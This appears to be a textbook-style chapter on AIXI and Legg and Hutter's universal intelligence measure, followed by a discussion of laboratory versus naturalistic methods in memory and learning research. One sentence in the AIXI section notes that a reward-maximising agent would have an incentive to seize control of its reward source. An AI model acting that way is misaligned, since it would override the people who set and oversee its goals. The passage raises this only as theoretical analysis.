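The ideal reasoner of decision theory must be given a list of hypotheses and a prior for each, as with the cyclist who considered only a flat battery and a blown bulb. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI that needs no such list. It begins with a prior over every environment that a computer program could simulate, learns by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

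### A score for any agent

AIXI is easiest to understand through a measure of intelligence that Hutter later published with Shane Legg. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compare psychologists' definitions, conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then express this definition mathematically.

An *environment* is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One example is a box with two buttons and a light. On each turn the light points left or right, the agent presses a button, and the box gives a reward of either 0.1 or 0. The game ends after ten presses, so the total reward can't exceed 1. Legg and Hutter also cap the total reward at 1, because an endless game could otherwise give an infinite amount. An agent's *value* in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect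 there.

The box might work in many ways. In the Left game, the left button always gives a reward. In the Switch game, a press is rewarded if it differs from the one before, and in the Light game, a press is rewarded if it matches the light. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most long, irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight, so one with a *K* of 3 has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8.

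These weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, such as the simplest rule for continuing a series of numbers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

An agent's score is its value in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up:

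Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments.

The measure is meant to favour good judgement over luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots her for it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player does worse in this game, but better in the many simpler games where patterns continue.

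### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose the three games with the box are the only environments. A stubborn agent always presses left. A learner uses two presses to find out which game it is in and gets the other eight right. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the table gives invented lengths for two computers.

| Game | Stubborn agent's reward | Learner's reward | Length and weight on computer A | Length and weight on computer B |
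|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| Switch | 0 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Light | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 6 bits, 1/64 |

On computer A, the stubborn agent scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5, or about 0.16, and the learner scores 0.25. On computer B, the stubborn agent scores about 0.51 and the learner 0.44, so the stubborn agent now counts as more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed.

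Legg and Hutter point out that *K* is nearly independent of the computer. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs using a translator, so switching computers adds at most the translator's length to *K*. In this example, no length changes by more than 2 bits, which would hardly matter when describing a long string. But a 2-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four, and a 100-bit translator could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

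Legg and Hutter's own comparisons look sensible. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low because it can do nothing else. A simple program that remembers which actions were rewarded scores higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it remembers more of its past or plans further ahead. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, which would differ considerably from what most people mean by intelligence.

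### How AIXI chooses

AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the measure. If the three games were the only ones, computer A's weights would give AIXI a prior of 0.4 for Left, 0.4 for Switch and 0.2 for Light.

In one possible run, the light first points right. AIXI presses left, which would earn a reward in the Left game, and gets nothing. That rules out Left and leaves probabilities of 2/3 for Switch and 1/3 for Light. The light now points left. AIXI would earn a reward by pressing right in Switch or left in Light. Either press will reveal which game it is, so AIXI presses right, which is more likely to earn a reward.

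For a game of two turns, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a planning rule that amounts to

max(*a*₁) Σ(*e*₁) max(*a*₂) Σ(*e*₂) (*r*₁ + *r*₂) × ξ(*e*₁*e*₂ | *a*₁*a*₂).

Each *a* is an action, each *e* is what the environment sends back, and *r* is the reward contained in *e*. The last term, ξ, is the weighted average of the probability of those results over all environments. At each Σ, AIXI adds up the possible results, and at each "max" it picks the best action. Each further turn adds another "max" and another Σ. With the box, each turn has eight possibilities (two buttons, two positions of the light, paid or not paid), so ten turns give more than a billion sequences.

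Like Beer's simulated creature, AIXI is a complete agent and extremely idealised. It perceives, learns, plans and acts, but it has unlimited computing power. No real computer could do its planning, and none could even calculate its weights exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every piece of data.

The reward also comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter wanted a way to give an agent any goal without assuming that it understands language, and they compare the reward to the treats people use to train animals. This is an odd way to describe people, who may learn the piano for pleasure without anyone rewarding them. AIXI is also designed only to maximise the reward signal, so it would have a strong incentive to seize control of whatever sends the rewards if it could.

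The last large idealisation is that AIXI is separate from the world it models. It affects the world only through its actions and receives only observations and rewards from it, so nothing that happens in the world can damage or alter AIXI.

### Removing the limits first

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends ideal models in *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on programs that would need impossibly large computers. His main example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess opponent is free to choose.

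In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a machine with unlimited computing power could play chess perfectly, by examining every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. He also suggested practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but programmers at least knew what they were trying to approximate.

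Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less. If someone can't describe a program that would work even on an impossibly large computer, they are confused about the problem itself, and a faster computer won't help. He concludes that they should clear up the confusion before worrying about speed.

The first step is true almost by definition, since a program that runs on a laptop would also run on a larger computer. But it doesn't follow that researchers must find the unlimited version first. Engineers sometimes build something that works before anyone can explain it. Language models, for example, learned to answer questions about trophies and suitcases without anyone writing down an ideal procedure. Yudkowsky could reply that having a working program is different from understanding the problem. That seems right, and it makes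 his method more convincing to people who want to understand intelligence than to people who only want to build it.

Yudkowsky also warns that a researcher can simplify away the wrong part of a problem. Suppose she is studying how an agent could trust a successor it has designed. She might give the agent unlimited computing power, so that it can simulate the successor exactly and check everything the successor will do. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, which excludes the interesting case of a successor at least as capable as the agent. He advises her to state exactly what she has simplified away, and to demand a solution that puts it back.

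### Time and energy

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argues in *Reductio ad Absurdum* that minds exist because time and energy are scarce. With endless time, an agent could solve any problem by trying every possibility, and it would not need intelligence. In his view, a theory that assumes unlimited computation, and so ignores time, therefore fails to describe intelligence. Intelligent creatures also think about time, for instance when they realise that they will miss a deadline.

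Legg and Hutter's measure counts the presses an agent uses up while learning, but not the time it spends thinking between them. The learner's score fell because it lost two of its ten presses while it worked out the rules. However, a chess player who takes a minute over each move and one who takes a thousand years get the same score if they make the same moves. Most people would hesitate to call the second player intelligent, and the two would be evaluated very differently under resource-rational analysis.

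Another reply is to add computational limits back to the ideal model. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Even if *l* is only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to consider. A more practical version, MC-AIXI, predicts using a restricted family of models and plans by sampling possible futures. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man without being told the rules.

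Researchers can approximate the measure too. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used random programs in a very simple programming language as environments and let several artificial agents play in them. The agents came out roughly in the expected order. This gives a usable test, though its results depend on the language Legg and Veness chose, just as the ranking of the two button-pressers depended on the computer. (ARC-AGI-3 also tests agents on unfamiliar small games, but people designed those games by hand.)

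These approximations show that the ideal can guide practical work. They don't fully resolve Thórisson's objection, because engineers supplied the restricted models and the sampling, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify what an agent should ignore when it is short of time.

Thórisson's second complaint is that AI researchers formalise too early. When they simplify a concept to fit the available mathematics, they may lose what made it interesting. He points out that the Wright brothers did not wait for a mature theory of aerodynamics. He is probably too hard on computer scientists, who have since the 1960s studied how many steps problems require, but his complaint applies to AIXI.

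### Beliefs that an agent never tests

Legg and Hutter could hope that the choice of computer would not matter for long, because an agent that learns should eventually correct a poor prior. An observer who only predicts can do this, since the evidence arrives whatever she believes. But AIXI has to take actions to get much of its evidence, and its prior can stop it from taking those actions.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that if it ever presses the right-hand button, it will receive no reward from then on, and about 1 per cent sure that the world will behave normally. As long as it presses left, it would see exactly the same things in either case, so it never learns which is true. It expects pressing right to earn at most about 1 per cent of the greatest possible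 reward. In an endless version of the Light game, always pressing left would earn half of the possible reward, so AIXI would never try the right-hand button.

The result holds for any fixed habit that a computer could carry out, as long as the habit keeps yielding slightly more reward than AIXI expects from abandoning it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess in a sequence of zeros and ones, and its habit is to guess only every third one correctly, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

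As a result, the measure can give an agent that does nothing nearly the highest possible score under one choice of computer, and give AIXI nearly the lowest under another. Hutter had also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every agent, because each has some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of computer. Computable versions have similar problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, describes a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

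Nobody has managed to define a "reasonable" computer precisely enough to rule out such priors as unnatural. Requiring short translators between computers doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the computer to translate from. In the feared-button example, programs for the ordinary computer need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, although the translator in the other direction may be much longer.

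Making the agent explore helps more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that sometimes tries actions it doesn't expect to be rewarding. Its average reward approaches the best it could still obtain, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. But to meet this standard of optimality, it has to take some actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where the best reward still available is tiny. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

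### An agent inside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no reason to think that the game is simulating her. A real agent's thinking, however, is part of the world, and the world can interfere with it. The usual example is an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. According to *Unbounded analysis*, nobody knows how to specify an agent that handles this properly, even with unlimited computing power. This counts in favour of Yudkowsky's method, which revealed a difficulty that faster computers won't remove, but it also shows how much AIXI leaves out.

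*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general problem. An agent larger than its world could store an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every action. If the agent is part of the world, an exact model must also include the agent in full detail. That part of the model alone would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

AIXI also has a problem with environments that contain another AIXI. It considers only the environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI.

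A simple game shows why it is hard to model agents that predict each other perfectly. Ann and Bob each press a left or right button. Ann wins if they press the same one, and Bob wins if they press different ones. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, Ann would copy Bob while Bob did the opposite of Ann, so no pair of choices would be consistent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. If giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle may answer at random. Each player can then press left half the time and correctly expect the other to do the same.

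In 2015, researchers at the same institute used this device to define a reflective AIXI, which does belong to the class of things it can consider. The next year, Leike and two colleagues proved that one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, though it can't tell when it has finished. That proof covered only programs that output zeros and ones. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended it to larger sets of outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). These theorems are about agents with unlimited time, which nobody has built. Wyeth and Hutter, who think highly of reflective AIXI, call this its main limitation, and a serious one.

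Wyeth and Hutter also examine a more direct repair, *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. Other researchers had assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that even in a very simple environment, where the reward equals the agent's last action (0 or 1), joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule for some endless sequences of actions. A small change to how it calculates probabilities removes the problem in every deterministic environment.

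The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because an imaginary adversary picks the actions in the proof and Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments, and the case of environments that involve chance remains open.

### The big world hypothesis

The objection about size applies even to an agent that never thinks about itself. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), Amii's announcement of a talk by Javed, such an agent can't represent the best way to behave, let alone follow it.

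An agent with very little memory may do well only by continually replacing what it knows. For example, an agent might have room for just one number, its prediction of tomorrow's temperature, in a country where every summer day is 25 degrees and every winter day is 5. If it can never change its prediction, it will be wrong by at least 10 degrees on average. If it always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, it will be wrong only when the season changes. An agent with room for a calendar could learn once when the seasons change and never be wrong again.

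This suggests that AIXI is misleading about what real learners should do. AIXI has room for every hypothesis and never has to discard a useful one, so a theorist who studied only AIXI might not expect a good learner to forget. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that agents have to keep updating their approximations because the world is much more complex than any agent or simulator.

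The unlimited agent is still useful as a yardstick. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that limits how much worse one simple learning method can do than the best unlimited agent. The limit depends on the size of the agent and the complexity of the environment, and it may be too loose to be informative if the environment is vastly more complex than the agent.

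In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that building a bigger agent can't solve the problem if the agent is part of the world. They represent the agent as a machine simulated inside a universal computer, and prove that an agent of any size faces the equivalent of a world with infinitely many states, of which it sees only a part.

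Lewandowski and colleagues also replace the reward with *interactivity*, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. They tested two kinds of neural network on a problem designed to evaluate interactivity. Deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, sustained more interactivity as they grew. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind that most AI systems use, had difficulty sustaining it. The proof is general, but the experiment covers only one artificial problem and doesn't show that large commercial systems would fail in the same way.

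### More like momentum or more like fitness

These disputes reflect a deeper disagreement about whether intelligence has a simple theory at all. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than biological fitness.

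Ngo thought that intelligence was probably more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics, since human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever it is made of. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but they have no such formula for it. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on the fox's food, parasites and rivals.

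Ngo didn't accept AIXI as a counterexample, even though it has an exact definition that fits on one line. He thought that explaining intelligence as a search through all possible programs was like explaining biology by pointing out that animals obey the laws of physics.

Legg and Hutter's measure also seems closer to fitness than to momentum. It defines an agent's intelligence by its results across many environments, much as biologists define an animal's fitness by its offspring. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open what those abilities are. Except in very simple cases, nobody can work out an agent's score from how it is built. One could therefore accept the measure and still agree with Ngo.

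Some supporters of ideal models replied that a theory can be useful without being like the theory of momentum. The mathematics of natural selection helps biologists understand how populations change, even though they can't calculate a fox's fitness from its fur. A theory of intelligence might likewise support rough predictions about real agents. Sceptics answered that engineers use physics to build things (satellite navigation would fail without corrections for relativity), whereas it is hard to name anything that depends on the mathematics of fitness. Animal breeding is a partial exception, since breeders use closely related mathematics to predict how much a herd will improve.

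The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Sceptics see no reason to expect an exact theory of intelligence, since most things have none. The other side can answer that computation also seemed too vague for mathematics until Alan Turing and others defined it. Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the one he was criticising.

He had earlier suggested that the real question was how much the limiting case of perfect intelligence reveals about actual advanced systems. The example of chess suggests that the answer may depend on what one wants to know. Shannon's exact account of perfect play defines a good move for programmers and shows that Poe was wrong. But it doesn't explain how Kasparov chose his moves, and nobody has a formula that predicts a player's strength from her knowledge of chess.

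## Laboratory tasks and natural behaviour

A psychologist studying how real chess players choose moves has to decide how closely the study should resemble ordinary play. She can show players single positions for a few seconds each in a quiet room, or watch them at a tournament. Psychologists have argued about this kind of choice most persistently in the study of memory.

### Syllables and stories

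Around 1879, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus set out to measure how quickly he forgot things. He needed many items that were equally hard to learn. He tried tones, numbers and stanzas from Byron's *Don Juan*, but the verses called up too many different meanings. He therefore made up nonsense syllables, such as "wez" and "hur", and arranged them in rows of 13. He read each row aloud, at two and a half syllables a second, until he could recite all of it. He was the only subject, and the experiment took seven months.

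Later he learned the same rows again and worked out how much effort he had saved. If a row takes 25 readings the first time and 20 the second, the saving is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. This measure can pick up traces of memory even when a person can't recall a single syllable.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus’s experiment with Dutch syllables. Dros was the only subject and spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

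| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus's saving | Dros's saving |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| About 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| About 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both men forgot a great deal in the first hour and then more and more slowly. Ebbinghaus summarised his results in a formula,

saving = 1.84 / ((log₁₀ *t*)^1.25 + 1.84),

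where *t* is the time in minutes. It gives 21 per cent after 31 days, which is what he measured. After one day it gives 30 per cent, but he measured 34. Murre and Dros think that the curve probably does jump upwards at about 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

The two men differ most after 31 days. Dros counted repetitions, and if he had measured time, as Ebbinghaus did, his saving at that interval would have been 9 per cent. He had also learned all the lists for that interval early in the experiment, when lists took him less time. Correcting for this raises the figure to about 14 per cent, still well below those of Ebbinghaus and two subjects in an earlier German replication. The general shape of the curve has therefore held for more than a century, but the exact numbers seem to depend on the person and perhaps the experiment's timetable. Ebbinghaus himself called his formula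 no more than a shorthand for results he had found once.

He also had some evidence that meaning could safely be left out. When he repeated his learning experiments with verses from *Don Juan*, he got the same main results with more scatter. *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* reports that people also forget sequences of tones fastest just after learning them.

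In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking people to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it down from memory at various times afterwards. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. People changed canoes to boats and supplied reasons for events that had puzzled them. Bartlett concluded that people largely reconstruct a story from a few remembered details and their general expectations. Ebbinghaus could hardly have discovered this with nonsense syllables, because they have almost no meaning for people to distort.

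Bartlett's looser method made his study hard to replicate. He did not publish his exact instructions, and according to Murre and Dros, every attempt failed until Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger succeeded in 1999.

### The everyday-memory dispute

For most of the following decades, memory researchers worked more like Ebbinghaus than like Bartlett. In 1978, the psychologist Ulric Neisser told a conference in Cardiff that this had been largely a waste of time. He said psychologists had "hardly ever studied" the interesting or socially significant aspects of memory, such as why people forget appointments or remember so little of early childhood. He considered their best-established laws, such as that people remember more if they study for longer, obvious to a child in kindergarten. He also doubted that the results would apply to ordinary life, where nobody memorises lists of unrelated words.

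Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, reply with a parable about an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members study rising dough in bakeries because they consider test tubes unnatural. Banaji and Crowder distinguish between lifelike methods and conclusions that apply widely. They think research should ideally have both, but that a researcher who has to choose should give up the lifelike methods.

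Banaji and Crowder argue that because real situations differ in countless ways, a researcher who doesn't know which feature of a situation produced her result can't tell where else to expect it. One study they criticised tested a woman's memory of a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia. Her husband, a psychologist, kept count of such things as the postcards she sent. About three months later, she estimated how often each of 27 kinds of event had happened, and she did better than people who had not been on the trip. Banaji and Crowder suspect that a simple laboratory experiment would have given much the same results, with better control over what happened and how often.

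They contrast this with a laboratory finding that people can repeat fewer words from a list if the words take longer to say. Digit names take longer to say in Welsh than in English, so two researchers predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower than English ones on the part of an intelligence test that involves repeating strings of digits, but not on other parts. Their prediction was correct. Nobody would have thought to make this comparison without the artificial experiment.

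Banaji and Crowder also argue that studying a complex phenomenon requires more control than studying a simple one. This is persuasive when a researcher wants to find a cause, but control doesn't ensure that the same cause matters much elsewhere, so someone has to check. For example, an 1897 study found that spreading practice over several days helped people learn nonsense syllables, and researchers later found that it also helped postal workers learn to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis point out in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* that laboratory researchers had seldom made such checks.

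Kvavilashvili and Ellis also think that Banaji and Crowder attacked a position that nobody held by the end of the 1980s. Neisser had never proposed giving up experiments. In 1976 he asked only that psychologists study the variables that matter in ordinary life instead of those that are easy to manage, and by 1988 he was praising recent laboratory work. *Natural Settings, Memory in* mentions nine replies to Banaji and Crowder published together in 1991, and most researchers in that debate regarded the two approaches as complementary.

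Part of the dispute was about what to measure. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) contrast treating memory as a storehouse, where researchers count the items left, with judging it by how well it corresponds to what happened. One witness to a robbery might report twelve details and get nine right, while another reports six and gets them all right. The first recalls more correct details, but a detective might prefer the second because everything she says is true. Ebbinghaus's savings measure fits the storehouse view, whereas Bartlett's question about how people change a story is about correspondence.

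### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik criticised laboratory methods on statistical grounds in the 1940s. Psychologists test a sample of people because they can't learn about people in general from one person. But they often test the whole sample in a single situation and then draw conclusions about situations in general. Brunswik wanted them to sample situations too, which he called *representative design*. To study how well people judge size, for example, he had someone follow a student about and interrupt her at irregular times to ask how big the thing in front of her was.

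A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose shoppers remember more of their list if they group it by aisle, and a psychologist wants to know how much this helps on average. The benefit varies from person to person by about 5 items and from one kind of shopping trip to another by about 2. If she tests *n* people, divided equally among *k* kinds of trip, the typical error of her estimate is

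√(5²/*n* + 2²/*k*).

This is about 2.1 items with 100 people on one kind of trip and 2.0 with 10,000 people on the same kind of trip, but it falls to 0.7 with 100 people spread over 20 kinds of trip.

Situations are harder to sample than people. A researcher can draw people's names from a register, but there is no register of situations, and she has to decide what counts as a situation. The features of natural situations are also often correlated. People may make long lists mainly before a big weekly shop, when they are also in a hurry, so a representative sample of trips would make it hard to separate the effect of a long list from that of haste.

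Brunswik also introduced the term *ecological validity*, by which he meant how reliably a cue indicates something in a person's surroundings, as dark clouds indicate rain. Later psychologists used it to mean roughly that a study is true to life. Kvavilashvili and Ellis complain that many of them never define it, and that those who do disagree about whether it concerns the realism of the task or how widely the results apply. Their own definition includes both but gives more weight to the second, so a study with nonsense syllables can be ecologically valid if its results hold outside the laboratory. Even a study in people's own homes can lack ecological validity. For example, if a researcher asks people to post a card on a certain date and doesn't know who wrote a reminder on the calendar, she may be measuring their use of calendars rather than their memory.

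### One theory in several settings

In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) want to keep simple experiments and add more realistic ones. A researcher turns a theory into a model and tests the model in a simplified task. She then tests the same model in tasks that include more of the variation found in ordinary life, and revises the theory where its predictions fail. She can add variation by widening a range already in the experiment, for example by using hundreds of kinds of object instead of ten, or by introducing something new that might matter, such as speech in an experiment that used only writing.

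The model has to perform the task itself, starting from the same pictures or words as the people, and predict behaviour it was not fitted to. It also has to express a theory, which rules out a network simply trained on experimental results, such as the language model Centaur. Since a model that meets these requirements may be hard to understand, Carvalho and Lampinen also ask for a simpler account of why it works. They want researchers to share collections of tests that anyone can add experiments to, so that a new model has to explain the old results as well. This is partly a response to Newell's complaint that psychologists' results did not combine into a general theory.

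It isn't always clear which of two tasks is more natural. In an example from Carvalho and Lampinen, 10 per cent of people who read about a runaway trolley said they would push someone off a footbridge to save five others, but 65 per cent pushed the person in virtual reality. Carvalho and Lampinen treat virtual reality as more natural because people have to act. But participants in virtual reality knew that nobody would die, and some may have behaved as they would in a game.

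### Mice in a maze

Their most striking case comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Each mouse spent a night in a cage joined by a tunnel to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Nobody handled or trained the mice. Ten of them were thirsty, and for these one dead end supplied water a drop at a time, with a 90-second wait between drops.

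All ten mice found the water within about 33 minutes. The shortest route from the entrance requires six correct decisions, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would take it about once in 729 attempts. After about ten rewards, the rate of wrong turns had fallen to roughly a third of its initial level. Late in the night, about three quarters of the trips from the entrance to the water had no wrong turns.

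Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with experiments in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel one way or the other, depending on where a light appears. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to learn this, and even then they get only about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfection. (Carvalho and Lampinen give this as 67 per cent accuracy, but with two equally likely answers it would be about 83 per cent, because guessing already gets half of them right.)

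Mice learn the route to the water in the maze after ten rewards and the rule for the wheel after 10,000 trials, which suggests that they learn about a thousand times faster in the maze. But the size of the difference depends on the measure. Rosenberg and colleagues also measure learning in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The route is nearly 10 bits and the rule is 1. They estimate that a mouse learns about 5,000 times as much per reward in the maze, and about 6,000 times as much per hour. Carvalho and Lampinen themselves say that comparing the two learning rates directly may not be meaningful.

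The maze and wheel tasks differ in almost every respect. Mice live in burrows, and evolution may have prepared them to learn about tunnels. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice quickly learn the shortest way to shelter while they explore, and suggests that they don't have to learn to prefer short routes. Nothing comparable would prepare a mouse for a steering wheel. The mouse in the maze can also go where it likes without interruption, and it learns a place instead of an arbitrary rule. Comparing the two tasks doesn't show how much each of these differences helps.

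The number of rewards is also a poor measure of experience. A mouse makes about 2,000 decisions an hour in the maze, most of them without any reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a different maze, and their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse is still learning the maze's layout. A mouse in the steering-wheel task has much less to discover by exploring. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some of its mistakes are attempts to explore, since a wrong answer is the only new thing it can try.

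The results do show that the 10,000 trials are weak evidence of how fast a mouse can learn in general. A natural task can also be controlled. The mice might have followed a trail of their own scent to the water, so Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze 180 degrees for four mice that already knew the way. A scent trail would now have led to the opposite end. Three of the mice went to the right place without visiting the wrong one, and the fourth visited the wrong one only once first. The researchers could probably have learned more about the thousandfold difference in the same way, by changing one feature of the maze at a time until the task resembled the steering-wheel task.

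### Looking for a kettle

Another of Carvalho and Lampinen's cases concerns human memory. Jason Helbing and colleagues placed people in a three-dimensional model of a home and told them to memorise some of the objects. People came across other objects while searching the rooms. They later recalled more of the objects from the search, although nobody had told them to memorise these, and put them back closer to their original positions.

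Carvalho and Lampinen conclude that tasks in which people deliberately memorise things may miss part of how memory works in natural behaviour. That is fair, but both tasks took place in the same sort of home, so the result reflects what people were trying to do, not how lifelike their surroundings were. People also memorise things deliberately in ordinary life, such as where they parked in a large car park.

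The difference in instructions leads to several others. Someone looking for a kettle thinks about where people keep kettles, compares what she sees with what she wants, and is pleased when she finds it. Any of these might help her remember the kettle, and better recall alone doesn't show which. One explanation comes from laboratory experiments with word lists, which had shown by the 1970s that people who judge what a word means can remember it about as well as people who try to memorise it. Banaji and Crowder could therefore say that the search only illustrates a principle laboratory researchers already knew. They would still have to explain why people remembered more after searching than after trying to memorise.

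### The café near the music school

The remaining case is about planning. A student learns that the music school is at the north end of campus, and on the way there she notices a café just off the path. Later, when she wants coffee, she heads north without much thought.

One theory is that she stores a forecast of what she will come across on each route she takes. When she wants something, she picks the route with the best forecast. This is fast, but her usual route to the music school never reaches the café, so its forecast doesn't include coffee. Another theory is that she works out a route when she needs it by imagining the possible steps. She can find the café this way, but it takes time.

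Earlier researchers tested people in artificial worlds of about 13 places. If we assume, for illustration, that imagining one place takes a hundredth of a second, a person could search all 13 in 0.13 seconds and seem to answer as quickly as she would from memory. The same search in a world of 10,000 places would take 100 seconds. Researchers therefore can't tell from a small world whether a quick answer comes from a stored plan or a new one.

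In larger worlds, Carvalho and colleagues found that people were quick and could also reach things near their old routes. Neither theory predicts both. They proposed that people mentally rehearse possible detours beforehand and store the results. The student may therefore have worked out how to get to the café while her goal was still the music school. Their model also predicted people's behaviour in a large two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which players see only part of the world at a time. The researchers restricted the possible paths and goal locations so that the theories would make different predictions.

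This is good evidence against the two simpler theories as they stood, but it distinguishes only between the theories the researchers compared. A person could also set off quickly because she has planned only the first few steps and intends to work out the rest on the way. Larger worlds also make demands on eyesight, memory and familiarity with games, which can affect how quickly people respond. The rehearsal model also needed extra mechanisms to stop it from overvaluing actions it should not take, which gives it more ways to fit the results.

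### Many causes of one behaviour

In the planning experiments, the larger world helped because the theories made different predictions about it. The larger world was also more natural, but that may not have mattered much. Carvalho and Lampinen cite a similar case in which people learn which button goes with each picture. With two or three pictures, someone who gradually learns the value of each button behaves much like someone who remembers what worked last time. With six, people can no longer hold them all in mind, and the two accounts predict different mistakes, although the task is hardly more like ordinary life.

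Researchers can also design a complicated task for this purpose. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* included a maze with the layout that best distinguished mice that head towards the goal from mice that know how the paths connect. A natural burrow might not distinguish them, because the path that leads towards home would often be the right one.

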